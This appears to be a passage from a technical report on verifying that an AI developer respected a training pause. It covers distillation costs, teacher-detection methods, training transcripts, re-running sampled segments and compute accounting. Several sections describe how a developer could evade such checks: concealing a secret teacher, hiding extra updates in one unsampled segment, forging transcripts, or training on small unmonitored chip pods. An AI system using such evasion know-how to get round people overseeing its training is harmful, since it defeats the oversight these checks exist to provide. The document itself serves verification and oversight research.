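The on-policy student moved less than a quarter as far as JustRL and about two thirds as far as DeepScaleR. Students that imitated written answers moved further than either teacher, which is consistent with the larger deltas that supervised training generally produces.

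The two students of DeepScaleR performed about equally well on two competition mathematics tests. The on-policy student averaged 33.2% and the student trained on written answers averaged 33.6%, compared with 26.8% for the original model. But the student trained on written answers had moved 17 times as far from the original model as the on-policy student. Its learning rate was ten times higher, which probably explains much of the difference in distance.

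On-policy distillation can change more of a model's weights than RL does. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, found that it left 51.6% of an 8-billion-weight model's weights unchanged, compared with 77.2% for RL from the same starting point. When they trained a 4-billion-weight student with teachers of 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, the unchanged share was 50.3%, 51.1% and 51.7% respectively, so making the teacher four times as large barely changed the result.

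### What the final stage costs

Alibaba's Qwen team compared RL with on-policy distillation from a common starting point, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes the results. RL took 17,920 GPU-hours and raised the score on the AIME24 mathematics test from 55.0% to 67.6%. Distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and reached 74.4%. The 1,800 GPU-hours cover the student's final stage but not the teacher's training.

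In its version of the experiment, Thinking Machines Lab raised an 8-billion-weight student from 60% to 70% on the same test in about 150 updates. The lab estimates that this took 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, half of it for running the teacher, which the calculation treats as having 32 billion weights although it had 8 billion. It also estimates that training the student to imitate written answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether the compute used to write them is included. This second estimate extrapolates a trend from 400,000 training prompts to 2 million.

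Another Thinking Machines Lab experiment is closer to the pause problem. The company trained a model with RL for 70 updates, then used the result to teach the original model, which matched it in fewer than 10 updates. The distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute in total than the RL, because the student could also learn from shorter answers and smaller batches. The company's explanation is that RL uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, while the student only has to learn the one that worked. Distillation could therefore make the detour through a discarded run, described earlier, very effective, since the delta would record only the few distillation updates.

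*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) finds that each update takes two forward passes and one backward pass in both distillation and RL, so the saving doesn't come from using less compute per update. A larger teacher adds a little compute, but after the initial stage, training steps ran faster than in RL because the student learned to give shorter answers, as the teacher did.

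A fresh student costs far more because it has to go through pretraining. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this kind of distillation in models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. In a simplified form, their cost formula is

compute ≈ 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and S and T stand for student and teacher. The terms cover training the student, running the teacher on the student's data and training the teacher. For a 70-billion-weight student on 10 trillion tokens, with a teacher of the same size, the first two terms alone come to 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

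When Busbridge and colleagues counted all three terms, ordinary training always produced a better student than distillation for the same compute. Distillation was more efficient only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a compute budget that grew with the student's size. A developer that trains a teacher only for concealment will therefore probably use more compute than ordinary training would need, at least in pretraining.

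### How much ability passes to the student

A student can get nearly everything its teacher gained from RL if both started from the same model. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 25 combinations of teacher and student on mathematics, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights and at most 580 updates. When teacher and student shared a starting model, the student's best score was within half a percentage point of direct RL at all five sizes. This slightly favors distillation, because the comparison uses the student's best checkpoint but the last checkpoint from RL. Bao and colleagues ran each combination only once.

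A small teacher can improve a much larger student. In every such pairing, the student's best score was higher than its teacher's. The 14-billion-weight student peaked at 77.7% with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with the largest. The hidden training could therefore involve a model much smaller than the snapshot, if the developer accepts a smaller gain.

Small students did worse with large teachers. The 0.5-billion-weight student peaked at 40.8% with a teacher of 3 billion weights but only 37.7% with one of 14 billion. Busbridge and colleagues found a similar capacity gap in pretraining, where making the teacher better eventually made the student worse. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the best choice of teacher also depends on the student's training budget, so the gap depends on more than size.

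A single test score can hide losses from distillation. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found that some students did better than before distillation when they had a few attempts at each problem, but worse when they had many. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%, and distillation changes these rates to 80% and zero. Its average on a single attempt rises from 26% to 40%. With 200 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the student would solve only the first.

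On-policy distillation transfers knowledge less easily than strategy. It grades only what the student writes, and a student that lacks the relevant facts may never write them. To build an assistant for its own staff, Thinking Machines Lab first had to train the model on company documents, which raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 36%. It then used distillation to restore the model's ability to follow instructions. The company considers pretraining very difficult to distill. A short final stage of distillation is therefore more likely to improve the snapshot's reasoning than to add many new facts.

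### Detecting a teacher

The snapshot can help the verifier find out whether the later model learned from a particular teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with an earlier checkpoint from the same family. It collects answers from several candidate teachers and measures each model's loss on them, which is lower when the model assigns the answers a higher probability. If the average loss on teacher A's answers falls from 1.20 for the snapshot to 0.90 for the later model, while the loss on teacher B's falls from 1.10 to 1.00, then A is the more likely teacher because the loss on its answers fell three times as much.

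Rawat and colleagues tested their method on 19 students that they had trained themselves, and it identified the correct teacher from four candidates every time. It also identified the correct teacher from ten candidates for all seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In a separate test, 32 training examples were enough to reveal the teacher. A signal that appears so early is useful for detecting distillation, but it doesn't show how much distillation took place.

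Those tests assumed the true teacher was on the list. Deciding whether the list included the teacher at all was harder, because the verifier needs a threshold for how far ahead the leading candidate must be. Rawat and colleagues set the threshold on some models and applied it to others. They removed the true teacher from the list in half the cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Result | New student, familiar teacher | New teacher |
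|---|---|---|
| Correct threshold decisions | 63 of 76 (82.9%) | 46 of 76 (60.5%) |
| False detections, true teacher removed | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

The false detections come from a stricter test, which also requires statistical significance and the same answer on two sets of prompts. That test found the true teacher for 13 of the 19 students. All six misses involved Llama 3.3 70B, the only teacher of the three that doesn't write out its reasoning. For the students of DeepSeek-R1, the method never identified the teacher when Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning text. They tested only students that had imitated written answers in their last stage of training, so the error rates may not hold for on-policy distillation.

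In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used a student image model's weights to generate test images, then picked the candidate teacher whose outputs were closest to the student's. With 100 test images, they picked the right teacher from four candidates for 87% to 89% of small image classifiers, and from three candidates for 75% to 79% of classifiers trained on a harder dataset. The method became unreliable when the teacher's outputs made up less than half of the student's training objective, so a developer might escape detection by mixing distillation with ordinary training.

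None of these methods can identify a teacher that the verifier has never seen. Rawat and colleagues and Shi and colleagues choose from a list, and *Leave It to the Experts* (2025), which covers models built from many specialized parts, starts from a suspected teacher that the tester can query. If the developer's secret model isn't on the list, the best possible result is "none of these", but Rawat and colleagues' test picked the wrong model instead five times out of 19.

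Another problem is that a fresh student has no earlier checkpoint for comparison. Rawat and colleagues had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. They used GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, instead and called their conclusion highly uncertain.

A teacher model's owner can make distillation easier to detect by marking the teacher's answers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a way to change the answers so that students trained on them carry a statistical trace. Over 100 trials, its test separated marked from unmarked students better than an older marking method did. This could help if the developer had copied another company's model, but a developer has no reason to mark a teacher it wants to hide.

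### Traces outside the weights

Distillation doesn't invalidate the lower bound on the final stage of training, but that bound can underestimate the total training behind the later model by any factor. Refining the weight comparison can't fix this, so the verifier has to look for the teacher model.

Training the teacher in the ledger would occupy 10,000 chips for about a month, if each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That use of chips and electricity is far harder to hide than a file, which is one reason to account for all of a developer's compute. The developer also has to store the teacher's weights at least until the final stage ends.

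On-policy distillation needs the teacher running throughout that stage. In Yu and colleagues' runs on the 1.5-billion-weight model, two of every six chips ran only the teacher. To repeat the declared 350 updates, a verifier would need the teacher too, because its grades determine each update. The developer would have to hand over the teacher or admit that it couldn't show how it got from the snapshot to the later model. If the student instead imitated written answers, the stored text would be enough to repeat the run, but the developer would still have to explain who wrote it.

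If the teacher belongs to another company, evidence from the developer's own chips covers only the final stage of training. The best evidence may then be that company's log of the developer's queries to the teacher.

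## Records that would turn an estimate into a bound

Records can supply some of the facts needed to set an upper limit. A developer can log its learning rate, batch size and data order as it trains, and the verifier can check those records by repeating parts of the run. Ruling out other runs is much harder because it requires accounting for all the developer's chips.

### Transcripts, re-running and weight logs

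Scher and Thiergart describe a registry of training transcripts. A transcript contains the checkpoints saved during a run and everything needed to repeat it, including the data, the settings and the random seeds. The verifier picks a few short stretches of the run, repeats each one from its starting checkpoint and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The checks would run in a mutually trusted data center, which could reveal only whether the transcript is correct.

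They also discuss having each chip occasionally log the part of the model in its memory, or a hash of it, and ideally sign the record so that nobody could alter it later. If a developer left a run out of its transcripts, the logs could contain weights that match no declared checkpoint. A pause should make the logs easier to interpret, because a chip that only serves the March snapshot holds the same weights every time.

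The table gives Scher and Thiergart's feasibility ratings and their estimates of development time.

| Record or check | What the verifier would learn | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training transcripts | Declared settings and data order | High | Under 1 year |
| Partial re-running | Whether the transcript is true | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Weight logging on chips | Which weights the chips held | Medium | 1–5 years |
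| Matching transcripts to logged weights | Whether the transcript explains the logs | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Compute accounting | How much compute is unexplained | Medium | Under 1 year |

These estimates date from November 2024 and describe how long the work would take, so "under 1 year" doesn't mean anyone has built the system since. Scher and Thiergart also warn that it may be impossible to show that a transcript is the only one that could have produced the logged weights.

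A developer can forge a transcript in two known ways. It can choose a starting point close to the model it wants to explain, or construct artificial data whose gradients push the weights toward that model. The hash published in March prevents the first because it fixes the starting point. To make the second harder, Choi and colleagues propose fixing the data order in advance with a random seed. In a pause, the developer could commit to its repair data before receiving the seed, so that it couldn't design the data around a known order.

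### What a checkpoint remembers

Language models remember recent training text better than older training text. In 2023, Choi and colleagues used this to check transcripts without repeating any training. They scored each text by subtracting the model's loss on it from the average loss on texts held back from training. A high score means the model predicts the text unusually well.

In GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models (70 million and 1 billion weights), the average score was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the text, and then declined. The pattern was clearer in the larger Pythia model. It also appeared when GPT-2 trained on the same data a second time.

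The jump in this score between two checkpoints gives a rough limit on how much declared data the developer skipped. The lowest tenth of jumps among the held-back texts sets a threshold. If the model trained on all the declared texts, very few of them should have jumps below it. If 2% do, compared with 10% of the held-back texts, the developer skipped at most about a fifth of the declared data. Choi and colleagues estimate that their checks take as little as 1.3% of the compute used for the original run.

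This test suits a verifier who suspects that a developer did less training than it declared. A pause verifier suspects that the developer did more, and can't check whether a model memorized a text without knowing which text to test. The test can confirm that the September model trained on the declared repair data, but not that it trained on nothing else.

### Re-running sampled segments

Two systems from 2026 repeat parts of the training instead. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model and wants to check that it did the work as ordered. The customer publishes the starting model, the data and all the settings. The company saves checkpoints at regular intervals and commits to them with hashes. After that, a random draw decides which segments a committee of verifiers will repeat.

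Su and colleagues ran repeats on ten kinds of GPU to learn how much an honest repeat can vary between chips. Their check allows three times that much variation. At the end of each segment, they compare the gradient at the committed weights with the gradient at the repeated weights. They chose gradients because clipping and scaling can make tampering hard to see in the weights.

In one set of tests, they tampered with 200 of 1,000 segments by dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, lowering the numerical precision or altering the inputs. OVIG detected every case. They also tested an attack that changes gradients to make a model give wrong answers chosen by the attacker. With no check, it succeeded for 86% of targets on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. It succeeded just as often when it had to pass a version of Choi and colleagues' memory test, but never when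 it had to pass OVIG.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to scientists checking one another's work. The system combines repeated segments with a statistical test that compares the submitted run's gradients with those from the verifier's full run.

| | OVIG | SciCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 4 billion weights, up to about 1 billion of them trained | 0.5 million weights |
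| Cost | 14.3% more compute when re-running 5% of segments | 1.5 to 2.3 times one full retraining |
| Honest work rejected | At most 0.433% of segments, or 1.1% with a tolerance set on other data | 0% to 4.4% of runs |
| Cheating missed | None in the segments checked | 31% to 47% of runs with a tenth fabricated |

SciCheck requires a lot of compute, mostly because the verifier does a full run of its own, which also sets the tolerance for the repeated segments. Repeating ten segments took less than a second and a half and did nearly all the useful checking. The statistical detectors were little better than chance at recognizing fabricated runs, because the forger had copied the statistics from real training.

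The misses are mostly a matter of luck in the draw. If a share s of the segments is fake and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of drawing only real ones is at most

(1 − s)^k.

With s = 0.1 and k = 10, that is 35%. Checking 29 segments would bring it below 5%.

This formula assumes that the cheating is spread over many segments, but a developer could hide all the extra training in one. Su and colleagues base their cost figure on a run of a million updates, divided into 500 segments of 2,000, of which the committee picks 25 at random to repeat. If the developer ran 200,000 updates in one segment and declared 2,000, the committee would have only a 5% chance of picking that segment.

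The verifier can improve these odds by measuring the weight change in all 500 segments, which takes no training, and repeating any that stand out. Choi and colleagues include this comparison in their checks, but a low learning rate could still make the long segment look ordinary. For a small repair, the verifier should repeat everything, since a thousand chips could repeat the 500 updates in the earlier example in about 35 minutes. Sampling becomes worthwhile for a long permitted run, since the same chips would need 24 days to repeat 500,000 updates but only 29 hours to repeat a twentieth of them.

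A pause verifier would also need the segments to form a chain of checkpoints from the March hash to the hash of the September model, with each segment beginning where the previous one ended. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that SciCheck, as described, would let somebody record one run and submit the model from another. OVIG already ties both ends of the chain to the declared models.

OVIG also relies on a financial penalty. In its cost example, a company that fails the audit loses a deposit of about $490. That might discourage a contractor from cutting corners on a small job, but a frontier developer would hardly notice it.

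### Accounting for all the other runs

Both systems check only the run that the developer declares, so neither would reveal a discarded branch. SciCheck lets scientists do unrecorded experiments before they submit a run, and Nguyen and colleagues state that it doesn't verify how the scientists arrived at the submitted recipe.

To put an upper limit on what the developer could have done elsewhere, the verifier has to start from the chips. In Scher and Thiergart's version of compute accounting, inspectors find out how many chips there are and where, and cameras help show that nobody moves them. The developer declares what the chips did, and the verifier checks as much of that declaration as possible. The developer then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

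Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could log every workload with its chip-hours, owner, code and data, then sort the workloads by whether they make models more capable. The company would publish the totals about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak for a slowdown, when companies would have a strong incentive to cheat. They particularly worry about work on outside computers and capability research labeled as something else. With additional measures, they think the error could fall to about 6%.

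The verifier can then add up an upper bound:

total training ≤ confirmed training + compute that nobody can account for.

Suppose a company has a million chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. In six months they can perform about 6.3 × 10²⁷ operations. If 6% of those operations are unexplained, the second term is 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The confirmed repair of 500 updates took 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so it hardly affects the total.

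A bound of 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP is not very reassuring. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, so the unexplained compute in this example would be enough for nearly four such runs. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong called the Claude figure bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. At the speed assumed here, 20,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in under five months.

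Better accounting could rule out a run of that size, but never a small one. With all its compute, the company could perform the 500 updates in about two seconds, so the accounting would have to be accurate to about one part in 7.5 million to rule out a second repair.

Restricting the chips physically has a similar limit. Scher and Thiergart favor grouping chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside a pod and very slow ones between pods. They think this could be ready within a year or two using existing technology. It would let the company serve customers while making large training runs impractical. But one pod could still run the 500 updates in under five hours, and about 480,000 in six months. To find out about training on that scale, a verifier may have to rely on interviews and whistleblower programs, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be effective and which need no new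 technology.

### Inferring compute from ability

A verifier without access to the chips would find it hard to infer the amount of training from how much the model improved, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes this fall to better algorithms and data.

Estimates differ on how quickly the training compute needed for a given ability falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates about sixfold a year. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) gives a personal estimate of 4.5-fold a year for useful tasks, and somewhat less than threefold for the model's loss alone. An ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of a two-year pause would take 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the end if the requirement fell sixfold a year, or 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it fell threefold a year.

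The verifier also learns little about one company's model from an average. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a new design saves at most a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but three quarters at 10²⁵. The pace of progress changes over time too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index of AI ability began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and RL.

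RL makes the inference particularly unreliable. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before RL. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), welcoming the idea but objecting that this loss doesn't depend on RL. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the figures he used.

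| OpenAI models compared | Pretraining loss | Ability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Nearly equal | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also warns that a developer could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that limiting pretraining could push companies toward more RL, which he considers riskier.

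Kaplan writes in his article that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. A pause verifier who made the same mistake would accuse an honest developer.

If ability tests show that the September model is much better than the snapshot, the verifier still has a good reason to ask for records, even if it can't say how many FLOP the improvement took. And if the pause is meant to prevent dangerous abilities, it makes sense to measure those directly, as Kaplan recommends doing alongside loss.

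### A procedure with four outcomes

Suppose the agreement allows repairs of up to 500 updates, with at most 4 million tokens per batch and a learning rate of at most 3 × 10⁻⁶. The limits on batch size and learning rate let the verifier calculate with the permitted values instead of relying on those the developer reports.

In March, the developer files hashes of the snapshot's full-precision weights and optimizer state, hashes of every other model and checkpoint it holds, and a list of its chips. Before each repair, it registers the data, code and settings. Both sides agree in advance on the tests and on how large a difference still counts as close, preferably based on trial runs from the snapshot.

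In September, the developer shows the verifier the new model and its transcript in confidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how this could work. Anthropic gave METR, an AI evaluation group, extensive access and kept the right to remove confidential information from the published version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing evidence. A pause verifier should have at least these rights.

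The verifier checks the snapshot against its March hash, confirms that the new model is the one in use, and then compares the two models. The comparison has four possible outcomes.

If the later model's weights are identical to the snapshot's, the hashes match or differ only because the developer saved the weights in another format. The verifier can approve the deployment after inspecting anything the developer loads alongside the weights, such as a trained prompt, but can't conclude that training stopped, so the accounting of chips has to continue.

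A result of "close" means that the models are related and the weight delta is no larger than the trial runs would produce. This justifies letting the developer keep using the model while the verifier repeats all 500 updates. If the repeat produces the new model, the verifier can confirm that the declared repair was sufficient. If the repair used distillation, the developer also has to disclose the teacher and account for its training. Without a transcript, the verifier can report only that the weights are consistent with a small repair.

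One failed repeat shouldn't count as a violation. In OVIG's worst case, 1.1% of honest segments failed when the tolerance came from different training data. If failures were independent, an honest developer would fail at least one of 25 segments about 24% of the time. The verifier should repeat a failed segment on other chips and check the tolerance before accusing the developer.

A "far" result means the models are related, but the delta is larger than the agreed range. In the earlier example, the largest weight change was 0.003, which needs at least 708 updates at the permitted learning rate. The developer may have run too many updates or used too high a learning rate, both of which the agreement forbids.

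A file that exceeds the limit may also have an innocent explanation, such as compressing, reordering or rescaling the weights after a permitted repair. The verifier should therefore ask for the original file and the conversion program. It is reasonable to stop any wider release of the model until the developer supplies them. If the original file also exceeds the limit and the developer can't explain why, the verifier can report a violation.

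If even tests designed for altered weights find no connection between the new model and the snapshot, the verifier can reject the claim that the new model is a repaired snapshot and suspend its use. The developer may have finished the model before March, in which case its hash should be among those filed then. Or the developer may have switched to another company's openly released model, which the verifier can check against the published file. If neither explanation holds, the developer has to produce a transcript that starts from random weights and show which chips ran the training, and when.
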